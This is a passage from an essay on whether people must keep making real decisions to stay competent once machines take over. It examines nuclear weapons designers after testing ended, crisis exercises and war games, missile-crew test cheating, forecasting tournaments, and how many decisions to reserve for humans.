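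All of these methods require people to keep examining real cases, because a planted case surprises someone only if it is hidden among real ones. Once a machine clears bags or scans without a person looking at them, a supervisor has nowhere to hide a planted case, and it becomes an ordinary exercise. An employer that wants to keep using planted cases therefore has to leave people some real cases to inspect, even if the machine makes the final decision on every case.

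## Nuclear weapons designers since the end of full-scale testing

American nuclear weapons designers still make real decisions, because every year they must judge whether ageing weapons would work. But since the last US explosive nuclear test, on 23 September 1992, they have never found out whether those judgements were right. Airport screeners, by contrast, learn almost at once when they miss a planted weapon.

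Most of these designers work at Los Alamos in New Mexico or Lawrence Livermore in California. Before 1992 they predicted how a new design would perform, and colleagues then exploded it, usually under the Nevada desert. The results were the final check on both the design and the designer's judgement, according to *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories*, a 2015 review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

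### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people cannot easily put into words. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), give the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store and copy.

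In an academic article the same year, MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that weapons design depends on physics and also on tacit knowledge, which designers acquire by working alongside experienced colleagues and comparing their predictions with test results. If the tests stop and the experienced designers retire, documents cannot preserve everything they knew. A later generation would have to rediscover part of it, so in a limited sense people could "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

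The article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on interviews with more than 40 current and retired staff of the two laboratories. Designers said that their computer programs left out some of the physics, so they had to judge which results to trust. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released came within 25 percent of it. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on the subject and given up. Interviewees estimated that a newcomer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and that the country had only 50 to 70 good designers in the late 1980s.

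Designers also had to judge many small matters. When a part got scratched during manufacture, the factory asked a laboratory whether the scratch would affect the weapon. Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each type of weapon.

MacKenzie and Spinardi warn that some of this testimony came from people who were fighting a test ban or whose jobs were under threat. The history of weapons programmes provides a partial check on the testimony. Livermore opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents but few people who had designed a weapon, and it had no successful test until March 1955, though it had also chosen not to copy Los Alamos's designs. Other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept as evidence against the strongest version of their view.

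An earlier pause in testing, from 1958 to 1961, is more relevant to what happens when feedback stops. Interviewees recalled that people came to trust the computer programs more during those three years, especially as some senior staff left. A later test showed that designers had severely underestimated how ageing affected many weapons. But this does not prove that their judgement had faded, since they might have made the same mistake in 1958.

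### What replaced the tests

In 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary called the weapons laboratories' directors to Washington to argue for more tests in a debate with three physicists who favoured a ban. According to *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* (Gusterson, 2015), one director eventually offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories got the same resources as before. The resulting programme, Stockpile Stewardship, cost $4.5 billion a year at first and more than $8 billion a year by 2015.

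Gusterson, an anthropologist who began studying Livermore in 1987, notes that within a decade the laboratory went from insisting that tests were essential to saying they were not. It had a financial interest in both positions, so neither was purely expert opinion.

The programme replaced the full test with several partial checks.

| Substitute | What can prove a designer wrong | What remains uncertain |
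|---|---|---|
| Computer simulation | Results of old tests | Whether it can predict the behaviour of aged weapons |
| Partial experiments | Measurements on real materials, without a nuclear explosion | How the whole weapon would behave |
| Fusion experiments | The energy released by a tiny fuel capsule | Whether skill at predicting this transfers to weapons |
| Peer review | Experts at the other laboratory | Mistakes that both laboratories make |
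| Design exercises | Reviewers, and tests of any prototype without a nuclear explosion | Whether the design would finally work |

Designers do not use a new simulation program until it reproduces the results of old tests, so its agreement with those results is weak evidence that it can predict a new case. *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons* (Hopkins and Sharp, 2019) adds that nearly all the old results come from newly made weapons, whereas designers now have to judge aged and refurbished ones.

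Partial experiments have known limits too. In 2014 the two laboratories identified a gap in their ability to evaluate how plutonium performs in a weapon, according to The Cipher Brief's *What's Impacting Assurance in the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile?*. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, identified the same gap two years later. The designers could therefore recognise at least this limit to their knowledge without a full test.

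Fusion experiments come closest to the old routine, because designers make a prediction and then see whether it was right. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility, lasers compress and heat a capsule of fuel. A former director of the facility predicted that by late 2012 the fuel would release more energy than the lasers delivered to it. According to a government report from that year, cited by Gusterson, the experiments were producing less energy than the simulations had predicted. The facility didn't reach its goal until December 2022, so experts with some of the world's best computers had been wrong by ten years. They found out because they could run the experiment. Their eventual success shows that they could learn from failed predictions, but not that they would be equally good at judging a weapon.

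The laboratories also review each other's work. The National Academies found this system healthy, but reviewers could miss a mistake if both laboratories had drawn the same wrong conclusion from the old tests.

Design exercises let younger staff make their own choices. In the late 1990s, designers at Los Alamos set up a two-year course that ended with a thesis and an oral defence before senior colleagues. In *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), McNamara, an anthropologist who spent six years at the laboratory, describes lectures in which veterans mixed technical lessons with stories of embarrassing failures and unexpected discoveries.

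A course still gives much less practice than designing a weapon and having it built. The National Academies found in 2015 that the laboratories had held no full design competition since 1992, only studies on paper and computer. They recommended competitions in which teams would build prototypes and test them without a nuclear explosion. The prototypes would never enter service. Later that year, Congress ordered the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, to keep exercising the full range of design skills and pass them on to younger staff.

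### Whether the substitutes work

The official assessments are reassuring. In *Nuclear Stockpile Reliability* (2019), Browne, a former director of Los Alamos, wrote that the weapons had been certified every year since 1997, with reviews by the laboratories, the military and independent advisers. In March 2026 JASON completed a study of the plutonium cores of US weapons. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) reports that JASON concluded that changes in the cores did not call the weapons' present performance into question. JASON assessed the weapons rather than the designers, but if weapons change slowly, designers have fewer difficult judgements to make.

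The judgements may get harder with time. Shank (2013), presenting an independent review of the laboratories to the Senate, said that the challenge of the coming decades would be to certify weapons that had aged and, in some cases, had never been tested underground.

Hopkins and Sharp, both veterans of Los Alamos, accept that Stockpile Stewardship has improved scientific understanding. But they argue that working without tests requires more judgement and removes the means of developing and checking it. Designers have to decide whether a small change in a weapon matters, and in the past some serious problems were discovered only in a test. Hopkins and Sharp also think the standard of proof has dropped from direct evidence that a weapon works to a lack of evidence that it doesn't.

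Browne replied that tests would increase confidence but could lead other countries to test too. He still suggested that an independent group examine how much confidence the current methods justify. Robert Monroe, a retired vice admiral, responded to the same article by calling for tests to resume immediately.

The designers' record cannot settle this argument. If their judgement had faded badly since 1992, the record might look the same, with a certificate every year and no failures, because nobody has set off a weapon. Designers told Gusterson that they were confident partly because they agreed with one another. But people who learned from the same teachers and programs may share the same mistakes, and experts' intuition is generally reliable only where they have had clear feedback. One senior designer compared an inexperienced colleague using a simulation program to a drunk driver who wrongly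 believes his judgement is excellent.

Even when nuclear tests were routine, they did not measure designers' judgement precisely. McNamara points out that they were too expensive to repeat often enough for statistical analysis. Nobody therefore has a reliable baseline from before 1992 against which to compare today's designers.

The laboratories could still measure part of the skill. They could give designers the details of an old test they had never studied, ask them to predict the result and compare the prediction with what happened. Including tests that had surprised the original designers would show whether newcomers recognise when a simulation is likely to be wrong. However, the simulation programs already fit many of the old results, so a designer could score well by trusting them. Scoring predictions that designers make before new fusion experiments would avoid this problem, but would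 test a related, less important skill.

Another approach is to make the job depend less on judgement. Ray Kidder, a Livermore designer who supported a test ban, wanted to replace ageing weapons with identical copies of tested designs, instead of gradually modifying those designs. But MacKenzie and Spinardi's sources pointed out that copies are never quite identical, because suppliers close, materials vary and new workers do things differently. Somebody would still have to judge which differences mattered.

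### A generation that has never seen a test

In 2015 the National Academies warned that the number of staff with hands-on experience of weapons design and explosive testing would fall to zero "in the next decade or so". A designer who started work at 27 and finished ten years of training just as testing ended would be 71 in 2026.

A laboratory could lose an ability as its veteran designers leave, even if nobody's own skills decline. A pilot who has stopped flying can relearn a faded skill, but a designer who has never compared a prediction with a full test has to learn the skill for the first time. Once the veterans have gone, nobody can teach it from experience.

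The loss would also be harder to notice than it is for a pilot who returns from a long absence and can remember having flown better. Designers trained since 1992 have never worked with full-scale tests, so they may not know which skills they lack.

The laboratories have tried to record what the veterans know by scanning documents and filming interviews. McNamara watched one retired scientist add notes to data from a test in the 1980s, explaining what might have distorted the measurements. A reader without test experience might not know to allow for these distortions. But McNamara doubts that an archive can preserve a skill, because people wrote the documents for colleagues who were preparing a particular test and already knew much of what was left out. Working with a veteran conveys more of this background. One young designer with two senior mentors spoke of learning "the lore".

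McNamara found the profession healthier than MacKenzie and Spinardi had expected. Los Alamos hired only about 115 scientists and engineers between 1993 and 1996, while more than 400 left, but the new programme later attracted committed recruits. The profession therefore survived, but this does not show that designers' judgement is as good as it was when they could run full-scale tests. A senior designer told McNamara that tests had once shown who the real experts were, and asked who would certify their replacements.

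The younger designers may be better than their predecessors at some of the work. They have more powerful simulations, and since about 2000 the laboratories have developed formal methods for estimating how close a weapon is to failing and how uncertain that estimate is. These methods put some of the veterans' unspoken doubts into a form that others can check and pass on. They help less with problems that nobody has thought to include in the calculation.

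### The call to resume testing

At the end of October 2025, President Trump said he had directed the Department of War (the Department of Defense, as renamed by his administration) to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. That department does not test nuclear weapons, as Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*. The Department of Energy tests them, and it has many ways to do so without a nuclear explosion. Statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify whether Trump meant explosive tests or tests of the systems that deliver the weapons.

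Since then, the government has also worked on detecting other countries' tests. On 30 September 2026, NNSA set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to get better at detecting small nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). According to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026), the aim was to detect a kind of test that China is accused of conducting in secret. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the administration wanted the US and China to visit each other's nuclear sites.

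Trump cited what other countries were doing as the reason for the order, not any decline in American designers' skill. Hopkins and Sharp, by contrast, argue that the United States can confirm it still knows how to design a nuclear weapon only by designing, building and testing one.

Skill is also part of the case against testing. Experts told Losey (*Experts*, 2025) that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and could catch up in nuclear knowledge. Rival designers would regain live practice along with American ones, and may have more to learn from it.

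A single test might expose a bad prediction, but it would do little to restore the old form of training. The United States carried out more than a dozen tests a year for most of the 1980s, and designers took up to ten years to train fully, so a new generation would need a long series of tests to gain comparable experience. The government would also have to rebuild the teams that ran the tests. Between 1996 and 2000, one of the Los Alamos groups that had measured the explosions lost most of its members to retirement.

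## Leaders and officers who rehearse crises they have never faced

A general can go a whole career without commanding in a major war, and a central banker without facing a banking panic. Real crises can't be arranged for practice, so any rule requiring these people to stay competent would have to rely on exercises. The rule would mostly be meant to preserve judgement, which even people who have lived through a crisis may not acquire.

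### When experience improves judgement

The psychologists Klein and Kahneman had expected to disagree about expert intuition, but they wrote a joint account of it. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of only one course of action, imagined how it would play out and went ahead if it seemed to work. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, even after results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

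Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that intuition becomes reliable only when the situation contains dependable cues to what will happen next and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting meets both conditions. A building often shows signs that it is about to collapse, and a commander who misreads them soon finds out. Long-range political forecasting lacks dependable cues, and Tetlock found that experts' forecasts of this kind were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

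Kahneman and Klein class war with poker, as an activity that is uncertain but regular enough for good moves to improve the odds. The bigger problem is that commanders get little feedback. A poker player sees hundreds of hands in a week, while few commanders direct more than one or two campaigns. The result of a decision may take months to appear, and by then it also depends on what thousands of other people did. Deciding whether to start a war is harder still, because it involves the kind of long-range political forecast that experts make badly.

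Financial crises are also hard to learn from. A central banker who rescues a bank never learns whether a panic would have followed without the rescue. Governments change the rules after each crisis, and banks change how they do business, so the warning signs of the last crisis may not appear before the next.

Real experience can even teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe a doctor in the early twentieth century who felt patients' tongues and predicted which of them would develop typhoid. The predictions kept coming true because the doctor was infecting the patients with his unwashed hands. A leader who mobilises troops because he expects an attack might likewise provoke one, and become more confident in his judgement.

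In some fields, experts may have little skill to preserve. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with those of formulas or other mechanical rules. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the experts in eight, with no difference in the other 65. But building such a formula requires many similar past cases, and there have been too few wars between nuclear powers. A government in a crisis may therefore have to rely on human judgement without evidence that it is good.

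### What people practise in games and exercises

In a war game, players take opposing sides, and each decision changes the situation the others face. The Swedish Defence University's *Wargaming and education* describes the main purpose of war games as practising military decisions against a thinking opponent. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through what they would do in an imaginary emergency. In a command post exercise, they work from an emergency centre and coordinate with other organisations in real time.

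NHS England requires hospitals to hold a tabletop exercise every year and both a command post exercise and a large live exercise every three years (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020, *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*). A tabletop exercise mainly teaches people the plan and who is responsible for what. A command post exercise adds practice at passing on information under time pressure, and a war game adds practice at predicting how an opponent will react.

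Organisations can run these exercises far more often than crises occur, and give players feedback the same day. However, the feedback comes from an umpire or the rules of the game, so players learn what the designers believe about war. Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, said that officers playing games at the Naval War College had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. This is one commander's recollection after a victory, and it still includes a surprise that the designers had missed.

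After a game, players also have to work out why it went as it did. Alme and Hvidsten (2022), who have run war games for students, warn that players may not switch from experiencing the game to reflecting on it, which can stop them from learning.

Specialists disagree about how well war games work. Halldale's *Gaming the Wargames* reports the view that there is "little to no empirical research" showing that they promote learning. *Wargaming Preferences* (2024), from Marine Corps University Press, argues that extensive research shows gains in knowledge and in skills such as negotiation and decision-making. The second claim covers many kinds of educational games, so it could be true even if nobody has shown that war games improve decisions in war.

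The most recent review, *Educational Wargaming in Higher Education* (Bennerstedt and Sjöblom, 2026), found 15 peer-reviewed studies published between 2014 and 2024. Many reported benefits, including better decision-making, but researchers often measured learning in limited and inconsistent ways. It also found a lack of long-term studies. A regulator therefore has no basis for deciding how often a general should play wargames, whereas the CPR trials give a rough interval for practice on a manikin.

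### A bombing eight weeks after a rehearsal

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and 116 others needed hospital treatment. Many of the city's health staff had recently rehearsed something very similar. In March, 108 of them had attended a tabletop exercise with about 400 imaginary casualties. A week later, hospitals and ambulance crews practised in real time for a bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport.

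Skryabina and colleagues surveyed 86 people who had responded to terrorist attacks that year, all but seven of them in Manchester.

| | Took part in a recent exercise (36) | Did not (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of their own training | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Average rating of their own response | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Average rating of their organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Said their main role was clear | 92% | 90% |

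Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. People who had practised felt better prepared, but they did not rate their own response significantly higher. The results consist of what volunteers remembered months later and include no independent measure of how well they made decisions or treated patients. Skryabina and colleagues nevertheless call these results "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response.

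The exercises may have helped even though the groups' ratings were similar. Some staff who had attended said that colleagues who had missed the exercises benefited from working with those who had gone, which would narrow the gap between the groups. Practice may also have made people judge themselves more strictly.

The interviews are better evidence because they link particular decisions to the rehearsal. The exercises had tested a new plan, still in draft, for dividing casualties among hospitals. One senior responder said managers would not have used it on the night without the confidence they gained from the second exercise. Staff at one hospital also moved patients through in one direction, as they had rehearsed. But few crises resemble a recent rehearsal so closely. One responder who had gone into "training mode" did not know whether they would have done so six months after the exercise.

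Exercises can also reveal problems that nobody then fixes. A public inquiry found that firefighters took more than two hours to reach the arena, partly because of poor communication between the emergency services. An exercise a year earlier had shown that the police officer in charge of the control room could become overloaded and fail to keep the other services informed.

Most other research on emergency exercises is weaker. Ten of the 15 articles in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, a 2025 review, each described only one exercise. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* adds that too little research exists to know whether the usual ways of assessing exercises work. Some studies measure more than confidence. *Training Nurses for Disasters* describes one in which 40 nursing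 students prepared for a bioterrorist attack. Those who trained by simulation retained more knowledge and showed better practical skills than those who attended a workshop. None of this research shows whether exercises help leaders make better choices when the plan does not fit.

### Missile crews and the cost of perfect scores

The American officers who would launch land-based nuclear missiles regularly rehearse for a nuclear war that has never happened. About 90 of them are on duty underground each day, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps*. In 2014 the Air Force expected crews to spend around 40 days a year in a launch simulator. They also took monthly tests on handling codes, operating the missiles and carrying out launch orders.

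In January 2014 the Air Force announced that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing test answers. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reported that investigators looked into 100 officers and cleared nine. The pass mark was 90 percent, but officers believed they needed 100 percent to be promoted, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lowther (2015), who had served on one of the investigating teams, wrote in *A year later* that nobody had cheated in order to pass.

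After the cheating came to light, Admiral Cecil Haney, the head of US Strategic Command, ordered the whole missile force to retake the test. Of the 472 officers who retook it, 95.6 percent passed, about the same share as in earlier years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*. Most officers probably knew the procedures. But they took the test during a scandal and had good reason to study hard, so the result does not show what they would have known on an ordinary day.

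The cheating made the monthly scores useless for finding out who needed more practice. When a career depends on a perfect score, people have a reason to hide the mistakes that a drill is supposed to reveal. An Air Force report concluded that demands for perfection were "unrealistic and unobtainable" and had encouraged dishonesty. In a survey for the report, 60 percent of respondents said squadron leaders knew about the cheating. According to the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, investigators found that leaders had pressed for high scores while tacitly accepting rule-bending.

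The Air Force first changed the monthly test to pass or fail. It then replaced the test with an extra simulator session in which, Lowther reports, crews could make mistakes without punishment. Such a session is probably better practice, but it gives a regulator less evidence of competence. One way to get both would be to leave frequent practice unscored and have outside examiners occasionally test crews with new questions.

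Even honest scores would be weak evidence of judgement, because a launch crew's job is to carry out a valid order quickly, and the president decides whether to give it. Judgement mattered more in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. He was right, but later said that he had been far from certain. A single correct call cannot show whether an officer was lucky or has a skill that training could pass on.

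### Whether real stakes change the choice

Players in a war game know that nobody will die. If people choose differently when the consequences are real, good decisions in a game may not predict good decisions in a war.

To test this, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought 192 students into a laboratory and showed each of them an electric shock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter told them that in 20 seconds the machine would give the five mice a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered the shock. Another 83 students only read about the situation and said what they would do.

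Of those who only read about the situation, 34 percent said they would not press the button, but in the laboratory only 16 percent did not press it. The laboratory group had also answered ten imaginary dilemmas a week or two earlier, most of them about sacrificing one person to save several. Their answers predicted how quickly students pressed the button and how much doubt and discomfort they felt about their choice, but not who would press it.

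Only about 31 students in the laboratory left the button alone, so the experiment could have missed a moderate link between their earlier answers and their choice. On average, the students also thought it 55 percent likely that no shock would come, although the results were similar without those who were certain of this. Colman, Gold and Pulford point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that earlier experiments had compared real and imaginary dilemmas, and that this one had changed the victims to mice. Bialek and colleagues (2019) reject the idea that imaginary dilemmas reveal little about real moral decisions.

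In experiments with money, people also choose differently when the stakes are real. Bostyn and colleagues cite a 2012 study by FeldmanHall's team, in which people were more willing to harm someone for profit in a real situation than in an imaginary version. In 2002 Holt and Laury asked people to make ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. With prizes of up to about $350, people chose the safer lottery an average of 7.2 times when the money was real and 5.3 times when it was imaginary. Raising the prizes made people much more cautious when the money was real but had little effect when it was imaginary.

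Real consequences made people more willing to shock a mouse and to hurt someone for money, but more careful with large sums. Nobody knows whether the players in a war game would be bolder or more cautious in a real war, so an umpire cannot apply a single correction to their decisions.

Danger can also change how people interpret information. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner during a fight with Iranian gunboats, killing 290 people. The airliner was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending. The Navy's investigation suggested that stress might have distorted how they interpreted their information. Kahneman and Klein note that the Navy then started a research programme on decisions under stress.

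Still, practice could improve people's reasoning without reproducing fear or responsibility. Kahneman and Klein attribute fire commanders' skill to both real experience and "virtual" experience, which includes fires they have only imagined or discussed. They also recommend the premortem, an exercise in which a team imagines that its plan has failed disastrously and each member spends two minutes writing down why. An official who gets used to this might also question a plan in a real crisis, much as pilots who had practised varied engine failures coped better with a new kind of failure.

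There is some evidence that people can reason well without real stakes. In 1999 Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much people were paid for performing well. Higher pay often made no difference to average performance, and helped mainly on tasks where people could do better by trying harder. This suggests that an exercise without real consequences can teach people to reason better, even if it cannot show what they would choose if lives depended on it.

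Real decisions do not necessarily provide the fear that exercises lack. A defence minister who approves budgets and postings every week has real responsibility, but gets no practice at deciding within minutes whether an attack is under way. Even if exercises are poor preparation for that decision, routine government work may be worse.

### Forecasting real events without controlling them

In a forecasting tournament, people work on real cases and get clear feedback without having power over anyone. Participants estimate the probability of events in the news, and the organisers score them once the outcome is known. From 2011 to 2015 a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a tournament with 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

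The Brier score measures a forecast's error. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not).

- If the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18.
- If it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98.

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.5.

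The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned volunteers to receive either training in probability or no training. The training took less than an hour and taught people, for example, to start by asking how often similar events had happened in the past.

| Season | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Improvement in Brier score with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 119 | 152 | 10% |
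| 2012–13 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

These gains are modest, but large for such a short course. Trained forecasters were ahead at the start and end of each season, which lasted eight to eleven months. Everyone kept forecasting throughout, so the results do not show how long the benefit would last without practice. The comparison also left out people who answered 30 questions or fewer, who might have benefited less.

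Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together also improved accuracy. Forecasters became better calibrated, meaning that when they gave events a 70 percent chance, closer to 70 percent of those events happened. They also became better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

The evidence for practice is less clear. People who made more forecasts on each question were more accurate, but they chose how often to forecast, and those who forecast most may have been better to begin with. Each update also let them use the latest news, which can improve a score without improving judgement. In the final season, people who had competed before did not do significantly better than newcomers. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports that the best forecasters saw forecasting as a skill that required deliberate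 practice, but they also reasoned better and were more open-minded than others.

These results don't contradict Tetlock's discouraging findings about experts, because the tournament's questions usually closed within months. They suggest people can learn to judge the near future better if they get regular scores. A finance ministry or a military staff could give its officials this practice cheaply, without waiting for a crisis.

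A decision depends on how bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose an official puts the chance of an attack at 20 percent, and an attack on unprepared troops would do ten times as much harm as mobilising them. If mobilising would prevent that harm, waiting has an expected harm of 0.2 × 10 = 2, against 1 for mobilising, so the government should mobilise. A leader who accepted the same forecast but thought mobilising was three times as harmful would wait.

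Mobilising might also make an attack more likely. The leader then needs one forecast for mobilising and another for waiting, but can later check only the forecast for the option chosen. Forecasters in a tournament seldom have this problem, because their answers do not affect the outcome. They also answer questions that someone else has written, whereas a leader may first have to notice that there is a decision to make.

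Tournaments are least informative about the worst dangers, because these are so rare. If the true chance of a nuclear attack this year is 1 in 1,000 and a forecaster says 1 in 100, the forecaster will almost certainly get a Brier score of 0.0002, which is nearly perfect. Yet a government that believed the forecast would prepare for a danger ten times as great as the real one. Feedback on more common events, such as border clashes or missile tests, would come sooner, but someone who judges those well may still misjudge the chance of nuclear war.

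## When a duty to stay competent becomes a duty to take part

Whether a duty to stay competent requires people to take part in real decisions depends on the skill, how well a simulator can imitate the work, and whether people find out if they were right.

| Case | Main skill | Good simulator? | Right answers known? | Live practice kept | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff, CPR | Motor | Yes | Yes, on a manikin | Little | Monthly drills beat rarer ones, at least on manikins |
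| Airline pilots, flying by hand | Motor | Yes | Yes | Landings and a few hours a year | Precision depends on recent practice, but most pilots still cope |
| Airline pilots, failed automation | Cognitive | For known faults | Yes, in a simulator | Almost none | Experienced pilots often lose track or misdiagnose |
| Reactor operators | Cognitive | For foreseen accidents | Yes, in a simulator | About 11 percent of full-time hours | Crews with both kinds of practice still fail in unfamiliar accidents |
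| Military surgeons | Motor and judgement | For some operations | Partly, from patients' outcomes | Many routine operations, few war injuries | Simulators help beginners, and heart surgeons do worse after days away |
| Endoscopists | Cognitive and motor | Not tested in the AI studies | Only for growths they find | Every case, often with AI | Unaided detection fell in Poland but not in Norway or Japan |
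| Airport screeners | Cognitive | Yes, including planted images | Yes, for planted images | Every bag, almost no bombs | People miss more when targets are rare |
| Weapons designers | Judgement | Partly | Not for full-scale performance | Yearly assessments without full tests | Nobody can tell whether judgement has faded |
| Leaders in a crisis | Judgement | Unproven | Seldom | None until a crisis | Exercises teach plans, with little evidence on decisions |

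### Testing the premises

Premise 1 was that a competence rule requires people to be able to do the task unaided. Whether it does depends on what has to happen when the machine fails. A pilot has to land the aircraft, but a bank can stop approving loans for a day. Gan and Gan point out that an organisation may need little or no human skill in reserve if it can safely delay decisions, suspend the service or bring in outside experts in time.

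An organisation can also make up for weak skill by being more cautious. In Gan and Gan's simulated example, reviewers who have lost most of their skill catch 21.5 percent of errors when the automated checker first fails, if they wrongly flag 5 percent of sound work. They catch 50.6 percent if the organisation lets them wrongly flag 20 percent. Legislators should therefore decide whether the work can wait before they decide how skilled people must be.

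Premise 2, that ability fades without practice, is true of many skills, though they fade at very different rates. But fading is only one reason people fail at things they seldom do. Screeners miss rare targets even though they search bags all day, and some of the pilots who struggled without a flight computer may never have been good at flying without one. More routine work would not solve the problem for either group.

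Premise 3, that only real decisions preserve the ability, is false as a general claim. People who rehearsed with a static display kept their skill at landing a simulated spacecraft for four months. The premise could still be true over several years, because the experiments on pilots and surgeons did not replace people's real work with simulator practice for that long.

No substitute for real decisions has been shown to maintain judgement, but the case that real decisions maintain it is also weak. Weapons designers make real judgements every year without learning whether they were right, and a minister's ordinary decisions are little like those in a crisis. People seem to need practice on cases like those they will face, followed by a clear result. A duty to stay competent therefore implies a duty to take part only where real work is the only source of such practice, or of something else the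 job requires, such as a reactor operator's knowledge of the plant's current condition.

### How many decisions to reserve

Suppose that in a given period *N* people each need *k* live cases and *D* decisions arise. The organisation must then reserve a share *Nk*/*D* of the decisions for people.

| People (*N*) | Live cases each (*k*) | Decisions (*D*) | Share to reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12 | 40,000 | 6% |
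| 200 | 3, with the other 9 on a simulator | 40,000 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 200% |

In the last example, half of the staff would go without practice even if the machine were switched off permanently. The employer would have to qualify fewer people, accept longer gaps between cases or find cases elsewhere. American military surgeons were in this position in 2019. About 670 general surgeons each needed 14,000 points to meet the threshold, and military hospitals had 5.79 million points available, so the required share was 162 percent.

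Qualifying fewer people can reduce the share of decisions reserved for humans as much as buying simulators can. If 50 people rather than 200 were enough to cover for the machine, the first employer would need to reserve only 1.5 percent of decisions, even without a simulator.

The formula treats all cases as equally instructive, so it can greatly understate the share that people need to handle. Suppose only 2 percent of the 40,000 decisions are hard enough to exercise the skill that people would need in a failure. That leaves 800 useful cases for 200 people who need 12 each, so they would need 300 percent of the useful cases, compared with 6 percent of all cases. If three quarters of the practice moved to simulators, they would still need 75 percent of the hard cases.

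Sharing cases has the opposite effect, because two surgeons who operate together can both learn from one patient, although the assistant gets less practice at making the decisions. The formula also leaves out timing. Twelve cases in one week followed by months without any may preserve less skill than one case a week.

The hardest number to find is *k*, the amount of practice required. Researchers have compared practice schedules for CPR, but American rules set minimum numbers of landings for pilots and shifts for reactor operators without specifying how much skill those minimums preserve. A regulator could start with a cautious figure, test people without the machine, and lower the figure if they still performed well.

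### Practising without deciding

Shadow decisions let people practise on real cases without giving anyone a worse decision. In the first example, each of the 200 people could record 12 judgements before seeing the machine's answer, while the machine still decided all 40,000 cases. The reserved share would fall to zero, but the employer would still pay for 2,400 human judgements.

How much people learn from recording their own judgments while a machine decides depends on whether the machine's decision changes what they can find out. A radiologist who records "no cancer" may learn from a later biopsy that this was wrong, whatever the machine's answer was. A loan officer who would have lent to someone the machine rejected will never learn whether that person would have repaid. The bank could grade the officer by the machine's answer, but this would teach the officer to copy the machine, including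 its mistakes.

People may also take less care over a decision that does not count. An employer could reduce this problem by acting on a few shadow decisions chosen at random, without revealing in advance which ones. If it acted on one in 20, people would decide only 120 of the 40,000 cases, or 0.3 percent, but would have a reason to take all 2,400 seriously. This method suits judgements that someone can write down, but not tasks such as landing a plane.

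Planted cases also leave the final decisions to the machine, but a supervisor hides them among real cases, so people have to keep inspecting the real ones.

Sending people to another institution increases *D* in the formula. If the 20 people in the last example could get ten cases a period between them elsewhere, each person would have one case.

Ordinary work might serve as practice if the machine helped in a different way. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower on later unaided exams than students without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers eliminated the loss. These students were learning something new, so the result does not show that hints would preserve an expert's existing skills.

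### Objections to reserving real decisions

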